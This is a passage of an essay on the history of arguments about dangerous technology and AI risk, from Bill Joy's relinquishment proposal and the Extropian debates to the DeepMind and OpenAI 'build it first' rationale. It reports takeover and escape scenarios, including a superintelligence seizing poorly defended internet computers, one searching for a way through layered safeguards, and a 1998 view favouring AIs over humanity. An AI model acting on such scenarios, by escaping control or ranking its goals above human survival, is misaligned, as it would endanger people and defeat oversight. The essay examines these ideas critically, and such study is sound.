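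Others shared Lanier's doubts. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old, and that robots could not learn in any significant way. They cited a 2000 conference on humanoid robots where specialists, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace people, collectively answered zero. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, said that faster chips would not become smarter ones. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, called this shortsighted and said machines were already getting smarter.

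The sceptics were wrong about this step. Molecular electronics did not take over, but chip makers kept shrinking the transistors on ordinary silicon chips, and researchers got round the software problem by training neural networks on examples instead of writing out every rule. Lanier had explicitly based his forecast for the next half-century of software on the previous one.

But he had his own fear, which does not depend on intelligent machines. If bad software keeps biotechnology expensive, a few very rich people might buy near-immortality and improved children, and by mid-century they might hardly belong to the same species as everyone else. This is close to Kaczynski's second case, in which the danger comes from the people who own the machines.

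### Escape and defence

Joy considered two alternatives before he proposed giving up any technology. One, which some people had suggested, was to leave Earth. He asked who would take responsibility for the great majority left behind, and he doubted that the emigrants would escape their problems.

The other idea was to build shields. Joy compared it with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to stop Soviet missiles, which the writer Arthur C. Clarke had called nonsense as a way of protecting a whole country. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system might develop an autoimmune disease and attack the living world it was meant to protect. He concluded that shields would come too late or be as dangerous as the things they defended against.

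In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) used computer viruses, which copy themselves, as a test case. When they first appeared, people feared they would wreck the networks they spread through. He estimated that antivirus software had kept the damage to well under 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this helped his case, since people would respond far more intensely to something lethal.

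But antivirus companies usually respond after a machine has been infected. Its owner can wipe it and restore the files, whereas nobody can bring back the first victims of a plague. Even an intense response is little use if most of the harm comes in the first few weeks. Still, Joy dismissed defence too quickly. His objection to Drexler's proposed immune system was good, but neither it nor his comparison with missiles has much bearing on vaccines or early detection of outbreaks, which do not threaten the biosphere.

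### The Stanford symposium

The public dispute over defence peaked on 1 April 2000, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" A Ceptual Institute report by an attendee puts the crowd at 700 to 800. The speakers were Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, and the astronomer Frank Drake. Hofstadter admitted that he had invited no serious doubters of machine intelligence, according to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, written by an audience member.

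Moravec argued that defences evolve. In the transcript at organism.earth, he says that dynamite already reproduces itself in a sense, because people pass on the recipe in books, and that societies have learned to cope with the occasional bomber. He says that an artificial disease might do considerable damage if somebody released it, but that a thousand times as many people would then work against it as had made it.

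According to notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Merkle gave three reasons against relinquishment: without research, people do not know what they are talking about; bad people will get the technology anyway; and technology saves lives. He wanted to find out first whether nanotechnology would favour attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles did. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favour, and Merkle said he was not sure.

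The Slashdot summary described that answer as embarrassing. A reader who had also been there disagreed, and recalled that when Joy polled the hall, about half the audience thought nanotechnology would favour attack and about a third thought it would favour defence. Merkle then asked who thought the question needed more study, and more than two-thirds raised their hands. They must have included many who had just voted.

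The vote suited Merkle but doesn't settle the matter. Researchers may have to develop much of a technology to learn whether it favours attackers, and by then attackers can read the results. Joy wanted to stop before that point. Merkle could fairly answer that Joy was asking people to give up a technology whose dangers nobody had measured.

On the question in the title, Holland thought intelligent machines would come eventually but not by 2100, because software had not kept pace with chips. He said predictions thirty years ahead always fail without a strong theory behind them. Koza estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, based on 10¹² connections each acting about a thousand times a second, and thought computers needed to become much faster. Kelly said there would be many kinds of intelligence and that they would free people, not replace them.

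Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up all work on software and hardware in case it harmed the world, and the audience laughed. Half an hour later, according to the Ceptual Institute account, Kurzweil conceded that pressing ahead with everything would probably be naive and that some caution was wise.

### How much to give up

Joy wanted to limit dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he never listed which kinds. He approved of golden rice, a crop modified to contain vitamin A, so he did not want to ban all genetic engineering. The person who summarized his speech for Slashdot found it compelling but came away unsure what form the limits would take.

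Kurzweil thought this was his real disagreement with Joy. He accepted that the dangers were real and that some work should be relinquished, but only in narrow areas. He argued that nanotechnology as a whole could not be stopped, because it is where miniaturisation leads and countless unconnected projects are making things smaller. A broad ban, he thought, would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. It would also mean telling cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the same techniques.

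As an example of narrow relinquishment, he pointed to guidelines from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. Researchers following them would not build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Merkle's "broadcast architecture" went further. The tiny machines would have to receive the instructions for their own construction from a central server instead of carrying them, so an operator could stop the copying by switching off the broadcast.

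Rules like these guard against accidents in the laboratories that follow them, but Max More, the Extropians' leader, saw that they do nothing to stop someone who wants to start a plague. His reply to Joy, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calls relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". More argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that could bring them medicine, wealth and weapons. If only the responsible ones stopped, the others would end up with the most powerful tools, so he wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences.

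More compared Joy with Pascal, who recommended belief in God because the possible loss was infinite and the sacrifice small. More's moral objection was that Joy had left out the sacrifice, which was the lives of all the people the forbidden technologies would have saved. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction of humanity".

A hypothetical calculation shows where Joy and More differ. Suppose relinquishment lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. With six billion people alive, that would save six million lives on average. About 50 million people died each year around 2000. If the technologies could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, delaying them by little more than a year would lose as many lives as relinquishment saved. Counting the people who would be born later makes the loss from extinction far larger. But More put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at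 practically zero and expected a partial ban to increase the danger. If he was right, relinquishment would not reduce the risk of extinction, so the severity of extinction would not be a reason to attempt it.

So they disagreed mostly about whether a ban can work. But More went further, writing that relinquishment might not be the best choice even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued growth and the search for knowledge above mere survival. People may take that view of their own lives, but he was recommending the risk for six billion others.

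Dertouzos objected that nobody has the foresight to choose which technologies to forgo. In the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he says we cannot even tell whether cars have been good for society on balance. This is a strong objection to judging technologies by their total effects, but a weaker one to a rule that forbids only what could kill everyone, since that rule does not require adding up all of a technology's benefits and harms.

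### Enforcing it

Joy knew that promises would not be enough, so he sketched how to check them. Inspectors would work as they do under arms treaties, but on an unprecedented scale and in computer networks as well as at physical sites. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even at high personal cost. He was answering Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project veteran who had asked all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction.

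Joy acknowledged that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from permitted work. Atomic tests are hard to hide and instruments can measure radioactivity, but the new technologies have civilian and military uses that are hard to separate. A laboratory that studies a virus to make a vaccine may own the same equipment as one trying to make it deadlier. Inspectors would have to look closely at legitimate companies, which would reduce people's privacy and expose trade secrets. Joy hoped that new forms of legal protection for intellectual property would make this acceptable, but still expected strong resistance.

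Max More predicted that enforcing Joy's proposed limits would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. But Kurzweil's alternative also had a drawback, since he wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance to enforce his narrow rules. Brown and Duguid thought Joy relied too much on the consciences of individual scientists, and called for new institutions like those created after the atomic bomb, such as the Atomic Energy Commission. They slightly understated his proposal, because an inspectorate on the scale he described would be a very large new institution.

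### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's best evidence that relinquishment can work was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he called "a shining example". President Nixon made the decision in 1969, without waiting for other countries. According to Joy, the government realised that inventing these weapons would take enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer if it never invented them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

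The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its own programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

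Joy mentioned none of this, though it was all public when he wrote. His footnote on the treaty even cites a talk by Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist whose team had traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the military plant.

Joy also called for "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons", but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because inspections might reveal companies' confidential information. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also mentioned, has inspectors and would have been a better model.

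None of this proves that Nixon was wrong. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving up biological weapons, even though its rival cheated. Pasechnik's defection also supports Joy's faith in whistleblowers, although it came some fifteen years after the secret programme began to grow. But a country that gave up advanced AI would lose a great deal, so it would find cheating much harder to ignore. American scientists also went on studying dangerous microbes and making vaccines. The country gave up one use of biology, which is much closer to Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment than to Joy's limits on knowledge.

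### Calls for a pause since 2023

The best-known later attempt at restraint came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies would not agree, but no leading laboratory paused.

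The signatories shared Joy's fear that machines would replace people, his belief that commercial competition was out of control, and his demand for verification. They did not use his argument that knowledge alone would be enough to build dangerous technology. A pause in training makes sense only if training is limited to a few large companies, whereas Joy had expected individuals and small groups to be able to build such technology. The letter's scope was also closer to Kurzweil's position, since it covered one class of systems for a limited time.

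In October 2025 the same institute published a statement that went further. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This is close to what Joy meant by relinquishment, because the ban has no end date and its conditions may never be met. The demand for public support is a practical version of Joy's wish that people could agree "as a species" on what they wanted before continuing. But the statement is only about a sentence long and doesn't cover how anyone would enforce the ban, which Joy discussed for several pages.

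By 2026 some heads of AI companies publicly supported a slowdown, which created a problem Joy had not foreseen. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on the 18th, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

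Joy wanted scientists and companies to hold back together, but worried that inspections would threaten their privacy and trade secrets. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to supply less, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement, whatever the motive. A government limit on every company would not require the companies to agree among themselves, but it would still need inspectors.

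## The Extropians and the turn to safety

Hardly anyone on the Extropians' email list shared Joy's wish to stop before intelligent machines arrived. The members argued about what superintelligence would be like, how suddenly it would come and whether people needed to survive it. In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, told them that trying to control it would be a dangerous mistake. Less than six years later, he believed that superintelligence would kill everyone if it was built carelessly, and he had published a plan for putting all of humanity in charge of it.

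### The discussion of September 1998

Vinge had said that the world after the singularity would be unknowable. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought conversations about the idea wandered too much for anyone to test it, so he organised a more focused one. By Hanson's account in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. After Vinge answered them, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list for two weeks.

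According to a popular analogy, people could no more understand posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond human ones, than insects can understand people. In the surviving posts from those weeks, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) disagreed about how much of the future people could foresee. Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out that insects do not understand anything, so a fair comparison has to use something they can do. A butterfly's instincts amount to a simple model of the world in which large animals are things to avoid, and this model works quite well on people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans. But a butterfly's model leaves out cars and insecticide, and predicting some of a posthuman's behavior would be little help to people if the behavior they failed to predict killed them.

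By then Vinge claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". Damien Sullivan, another member, thought this had already happened. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them, because contracts, prices and writing let thousands of people combine what they know. Companies are not superintelligences by Bostrom's definition, but Sullivan's comparison is relevant to control because people rely on laws and markets to cope with companies, rather than on every company being kind.

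The members also disagreed about how fast progress would become. Vinge had suggested that machines able to run simulations faster than brains can would make progress look almost vertical. Hanson objected that economic history did not support this. Progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and in the past century computers had become vastly faster without speeding up progress much. Finney answered that computers might not yet have been powerful enough to make a difference. If so, the earlier record is weak evidence about what happens once they are. Hanson replied that even if computers came to do most of the world's thinking, output might double every two years. It would then grow 32-fold in a decade, but people would still have time to react.

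Finney answered that computers might not yet have been powerful enough to make a difference. If so, the record up to then is weak evidence of what will happen once they are.

Max More was sure that someone would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered with a model of an AI that rewrites its own program. Each gain in intelligence lets the AI make its code more efficient, and better code makes it more intelligent. If each improvement leads to another nine-tenths as large, the gains add up to ten times the first one, and the AI stalls. If each leads to another at least as large, nothing in the model stops the AI from improving. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would stall below human level and then rapidly surpass it, but he repeatedly admitted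 that More could be right.

Vinge thought a very sudden take-off was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage complicated software. Hanson wanted him to defend his views on timing, but eventually wrote "O.K. Uncle" and gave up.

### "Us or Them"

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) to the list on 18 November that year. It included what he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He did not yet expect to have to choose between people and machines. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled having been sure that the "Powers" (superintelligences) would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one.

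By September 1998 he had dropped the second half of that belief. He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for their atoms anyway. He told the other participants in Hanson's discussion that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with "Them". His reasoning can be set out like this:

1. There is a truth about what is good, which does not depend on what anyone happens to want.
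2. A more intelligent mind is better at discovering that truth.
3. A mind that discovers it will act on it.

Conclusion: people should build a superintelligence as soon as they can and should not impose their own goals on it.

Anyone who accepts all three premises has to treat a superintelligence's decision to kill humanity as evidence that humanity ought to die. Yudkowsky accepted this conclusion, asking, "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", and adding that every earlier generation had died too. He also thought people had no safe alternative, since the world would otherwise end in a nuclear or nanotechnology war.

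A member who called himself den Otter wanted human survival to come first. He proposed that transhumanists get rich, set up a research centre and become the first superintelligences by gradually enhancing their own minds. Yudkowsky replied on 8 September 1998 that enhancing brains would take at least a decade, which the world might not have, and that he trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs. He also thought that controlling a superintelligence would require making it insane by shielding it from the truth, which would be more dangerous than leaving it free.

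Yudkowsky could see where his argument might fail. If morality was merely a product of evolution, he wrote, he could be "suicidally wrong". He therefore wanted to give the AI only a provisional goal, to find out what was truly worth doing, and expected it to go inert if it found that nothing was. But a machine might search for a very long time before concluding this, and could use the Earth's matter to build more computers for the search.

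Bostrom rejected the third premise in the same discussion. He called it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being will turn to some worthy goal. He argued that a superintelligence could care only about making as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine. He expected a superintelligence to keep the values its builders gave it unless they made a serious mistake, which would make it matter a great deal who the builders were.

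### The premise that changed

For the next two years Yudkowsky kept trying to speed AI up. In *Dreams of Transcendence* (1999), he still wanted to "serve the ultimate good". *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an organisation to bring about the singularity by 2010, or preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 for much the same purpose.

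A year later, in his first long work on safety, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to describe a design for an AI that would be reliably benevolent. He did not want programmers to fix its goals permanently, because they might get them wrong. The AI would treat what they told it about right and wrong as evidence, and could conclude that they had made a mistake. In blog posts from 2008, he recalled that he had taken up the problem as a kind of insurance, in case there turned out to be no objective morality for a machine to discover.

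By 2004 Yudkowsky had abandoned the old argument. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that at sixteen he had made a "huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked", which had led him to think that he could build a powerful self-improving machine and simply let it run. He admitted the problem to himself only at twenty, around the time he founded the institute. He has since called everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete.

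He gave up the premise that a smarter mind would discover what is right and follow it, but he kept most of his other premises. He still thought that AI could improve itself very quickly and that nobody could stop it once it had, but he now saw these as reasons for alarm. No new experiment had changed his mind, and no machine existed on which he could have tested either view.

Some philosophers hold that anyone who fully understands a moral truth will be moved by it. If they are right, a superintelligence might turn out well whatever its builders do. But a chess program still plays to win as it gets better, and risking everyone's life on this theory would be reckless when people could build the machine to care from the start. Yudkowsky thought people would lose little by taking this precaution even if the theory were true, because a machine that worked out what people would want after more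 reflection would also find any moral argument that could persuade them all.

He now expected disaster by default. If programmers rewarded an AI for making people smile, he thought it might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. A short list of moral rules would not help much, because people have hundreds of drives and the machine would ignore any the list left out. Careful builders had to do more than get self-improvement working, which was all careless ones needed. They also had to choose the right goal and keep it intact as the machine rewrote itself. Faster computers helped only the careless builders, who could succeed by trial and error.

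In a 2010 blog post, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called this the institute's "Scary Idea". He accepted that advanced AI was risky, but complained that he could find no clear argument for the stronger claim and had to construct one himself. His complaint was a fair criticism of the 2004 paper, where Yudkowsky asserted with little argument that careless builders would kill everyone. Even if most of the goals an AI could have would be deadly, builders do not choose goals at random, so he also needed to show that builders who tried to choose safe ones would usually fail.

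### What humanity would want

*Coherent extrapolated volition* was Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should do. He used "volition" to mean what a person really wants, as opposed to what they ask for. For example, Fred might ask for box A because he wants a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, even though he asked for it.

The AI would start with a detailed model of each living person's mind. It would predict what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had matured further alongside everyone else. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI might predict that this better Fred would be horrified by the murder. If so, it would not count the murder among his wishes. It would then compare everybody's predicted wishes and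 act where they agreed.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold back in three cases: when it could not predict a person's wishes reliably, when the wishes contradicted one another, and when the person today would find them hard to recognise as their own. He also wanted it to require much more agreement before steering humanity towards a particular future than before preventing one. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, he wanted the AI to shut itself down safely.

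The AI would also check whether people would want such a system at all, and if not, it would replace itself or disappear. Yudkowsky therefore regarded the scheme as a starting point. He revised it within two days of writing it because he feared his rules about agreement would make it too hard for humanity to adopt better ones.

The proposal was meant to deny control to both the builders and the machine. He wrote that programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. To defend this, he imagined al-Qaeda members building a superintelligence and sincerely wanting to avoid a terrible mistake. An outsider would not want them to program in their present beliefs, and they would not want an American atheist to program in his. Both sides could accept a rule of asking what everyone would want on reflection, but partly because each expected reflection to prove it right.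 The side that turned out to be wrong might then want to switch the machine off.

Only people alive at the start would count. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, chimpanzees would be included only if those people's predicted wishes favored it, and the same would have to apply to digital minds. Beings with moral status could be left out if humans, even after reflection, did not care about them. He considered giving each individual their own wish, but worried about infants, whose minds contain no plan to grow into adults. He also argued that humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back, so starting with the collective one was safer.

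There may also be no single answer to what a person would want if they knew more. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. Education could turn the first into somebody like the second, but a different education could turn him into a priest or a soldier. What he would want depends on what he learns, in what order and from whom. Yudkowsky conceded that different methods of prediction might lead to different futures, and did not mind as long as each was a good place to live. But then the programmers choose among those futures when they choose the method, even if they try not to.

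He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But moral progress can look like a malfunction. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who vetoed every shocking outcome would block such improvements, while one who let shocking outcomes through might miss a real failure.

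Yudkowsky told people not to claim to know what others really want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's real wishes. He made an exception for an AI because it could predict people far more reliably and would not have evolved the human urge to meddle. But people would have to trust its builders on both points before the AI was switched on.

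The plan also had to finish before every less careful project. Yudkowsky worried less about terrorists than about brilliant, well-meaning young researchers with millions in venture capital. Six years later, he nevertheless introduced one such researcher, Demis Hassabis, to Peter Thiel.

### Hanson's alternative

Hanson doubted that any one builder's values would matter so much. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden take-off.

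Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It improves its tools, uses those to make still better ones, and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

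He then listed conditions that keep one competitor from getting far ahead of the rest. Rivals learn from one another's work, share technical standards, and buy each other's parts and services, so the winner's suppliers gain too. He thought the benefits of farming and industry had spread more widely than those of earlier transitions mainly because information had become harder to keep secret, and he expected this to continue.

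Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved people's tools but not their minds, whereas an AI could improve its own mind. He added that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and defend them against its rivals. He also argued that projects with different values would have less reason to share than Engelbart had when he gave other scientists the mouse.

If Hanson was right, no designer would have to work out what humanity wants, because no single machine could impose it. Many people, companies and AIs with different values would live together under laws and trade with one another. In a 2009 blog post, Hanson compared humans living among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they should care mostly that the locals respect their property. He expected robots to keep property law because they would need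 it to deal with one another.

That is a reasonable hope, but people have often upheld property law among themselves while taking land from outsiders. Retirees can also appeal to their governments, which humans could not do if the robots were stronger than every government. Law protects the weak best when the strong would suffer from breaking it, but superintelligences might be able to rob humans without putting their own contracts at risk.

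Several companies have since built AI systems of similar ability, and ideas have spread quickly among them, much as Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky was mainly predicting what would happen once AI could improve itself without people.

### The reunion of January 2026

In January 2026, Yudkowsky debated AI online with three other veterans of the list: Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists, reports that the four disagreed about almost everything that mattered. Vita-More said that they were "not aligned," even though they were all good people who had known each other for decades.

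Yudkowsky now considered Friendly AI a failed project. He had imagined programmers who understood the mind they were designing, but companies train today's language models on data and cannot see in detail why they work. He argued that a superintelligence made this way would inevitably cause human extinction. Others answered that language models might serve only as tools for building a system that is easier to inspect.

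More argued, as he had against Joy, that people would also die if the technology were not built, since AI could help prevent ageing. Yudkowsky's opponents proposed layering several imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. If four safeguards each stop nine failures in ten, and they fail independently, only one failure in ten thousand gets past them all. But a superintelligence trying to escape would look for a way through all four, so we could not assume that they would fail independently.

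Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He said he would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. Joy had asked only for inspectors and a code of conduct. Some participants preferred to enhance human brains so that people could keep up with the machines, as den Otter had proposed in 1998. Yudkowsky was still sceptical of that idea.

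## The argument for building it first

Yudkowsky thought a careful project had to finish before every careless one, but his institute never came close to building an advanced AI. From 2010, other people who shared some of his fears started companies that might. Their case for doing so went roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever any one group decides.
2. Some builders would take more care than others.
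3. The outcome will depend largely on who builds it first.

Conclusion: careful people should try to build it first.

People who argued for building AI first shared Kurzweil's premise that the technology was inevitable, but they took it as a reason to join in, where he had used it to argue against attempting a broad ban. The more dangerous people think AI is, the stronger their reason to build it, so long as they trust themselves more than their rivals.

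The physicists at Los Alamos had reasoned the same way about Hitler. Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. But the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, sooner than it could have without the designs that spies copied at Los Alamos.

### DeepMind

In the Persuasion interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, a journalist who wrote a biography of Demis Hassabis, traces DeepMind to a lecture on AI safety where Hassabis met Shane Legg. Legg already knew people around the Singularity Institute. According to *Book Review*, a Substack essay on Mallaby's biography, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them to Peter Thiel.

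Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel. He planned to start with chess because he knew Thiel loved it, and Hassabis himself had once been the world's second-best player under 14. Thiel invested in 2010, when few people were interested in AI. That lack of interest was partly why he liked the idea, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography. By late 2012 he would not invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

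In 2010, no rival was about to finish building advanced AI, so the claim that somebody would build it could only mean that somebody would do so eventually. The founders could answer that a head start is easiest to get before a race begins, but a company that shows investors what is possible may also start the race.

The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, saw no contradiction in building a technology that worried him. He expected huge benefits from it and wanted to reduce the dangers without stopping or pausing the work. He was right that this is consistent, just as surgeons operate while knowing better than most people how operations go wrong. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom were also trying to reduce the dangers, without running an AI company, so Suleyman needed a reason to think building would help more than studying. A plausible one is that builders can test safety methods on real systems.

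About two years after Thiel's investment, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund and arranged a tour of SpaceX. Over lunch there, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them too, which Musk had not considered. Similar doubts had helped lead Joy to relinquishment, but Musk bought a small share in DeepMind to be closer to the people building the machines.

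According to both reviews of Mallaby's book, Musk then boasted about his investment to Larry Page, which helped bring DeepMind to Google's attention. If so, an investment he made to keep an eye on AI helped bring the leading laboratory under Google, whose control of AI he came to fear.

Hassabis was tired of raising money. Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis* quotes him recalling that he was "fed up with scrambling around" to justify his work and expected Google to give him enough computers to "solve intelligence". He sold the company to Google in 2014, on conditions meant to limit what Google could do with the technology. Building advanced AI first takes a great deal of money, and the people who supply it usually want a say. A careful founder can therefore improve the odds of finishing first by giving up some control over the technology, even though that control was the reason to finish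 first.

### Someone other than Google

Sam Altman made this argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange, which later became evidence in a lawsuit between them. Altman had considered whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up programme he ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. He thought many of the fifty or so best researchers would join. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

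The email does not explain why somebody else would be more careful than Google. In June, Altman wrote that the aim was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", in the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He therefore equated safety with spreading power among many people. Hassabis had nearly the opposite idea. According to the LessWrong review, he hoped to gather the best researchers on one team, and sometimes imagined a secluded centre where they would work only on safe superintelligence.

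Each plan looked dangerous to people who preferred the other. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 message in which Musk said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they too feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", but that the company structure Musk was demanding would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they did not think his word was enough.

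Altman had also been preparing a public letter on regulation. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he suggests waiting to release it until the new laboratory was under way, because he suspected more people would support it then. Musk agreed. But regulation could have made every builder, including Google, more careful without adding a competitor. Waiting also meant that they would have their own laboratory to protect when the discussion began.

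### When entering the race helps

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a new competitor may make everyone less careful. To see how much this matters, let *R* be the risk of disaster if a rival builds advanced AI first, and *r* the lower risk if the newcomer does. Let *q* be the newcomer's chance of being first, and *d* the amount by which its entry raises both risks.

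If the newcomer stays out, the risk is *R*. If it enters, the risk is

*q*(*r* + *d*) + (1 − *q*)(*R* + *d*) = *R* + *d* − *q*(*R* − *r*).

So entry reduces the risk only if *q*(*R* − *r*) > *d*.

Suppose the rivals' risk is 20%, the newcomer's is 10%, and the newcomer has a 30% chance of being first. Then *q*(*R* − *r*) is 30% of 10 percentage points, or 3 points. If entry adds 1 point to everyone's risk, the total falls from 20% to 18%. If it adds 5 points, the total rises to 22%. Although the newcomer is half as risky as its rivals, its entry reduces the total only if it adds less than 3 points, because the newcomer will probably not be first, while the extra haste raises the risk whoever is first.

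Founders have to estimate these numbers themselves, and people who start companies tend to be optimistic. If the newcomer's risk is really 17% and its chance of winning is 15%, the benefit shrinks to less than half a percentage point. The risk also has to be judged for the time when advanced AI is actually built, and different people may be in charge by then. Musk left OpenAI in 2018, and the Substack reviewer reports that Hassabis stepped back from running DeepMind in 2026.

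A newcomer may also beat a careful rival instead of a reckless one. If OpenAI was most likely to finish first by beating DeepMind, then *R* should be DeepMind's risk, not that of some reckless company. If DeepMind had been as careful as its founders intended, replacing it would have gained very little.

The formula also holds only if somebody is certain to build the machine whether or not the newcomer enters. Suppose the chance is only 50% if the newcomer stays out, but 100% if it enters. Then entering raises the risk from 10% to 17%, even if no one becomes less careful. This objection was more serious in 2010, when hardly anybody was trying to build the machine, than in 2015, when Google owned DeepMind and several large companies were competing for researchers.

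### A model of the race

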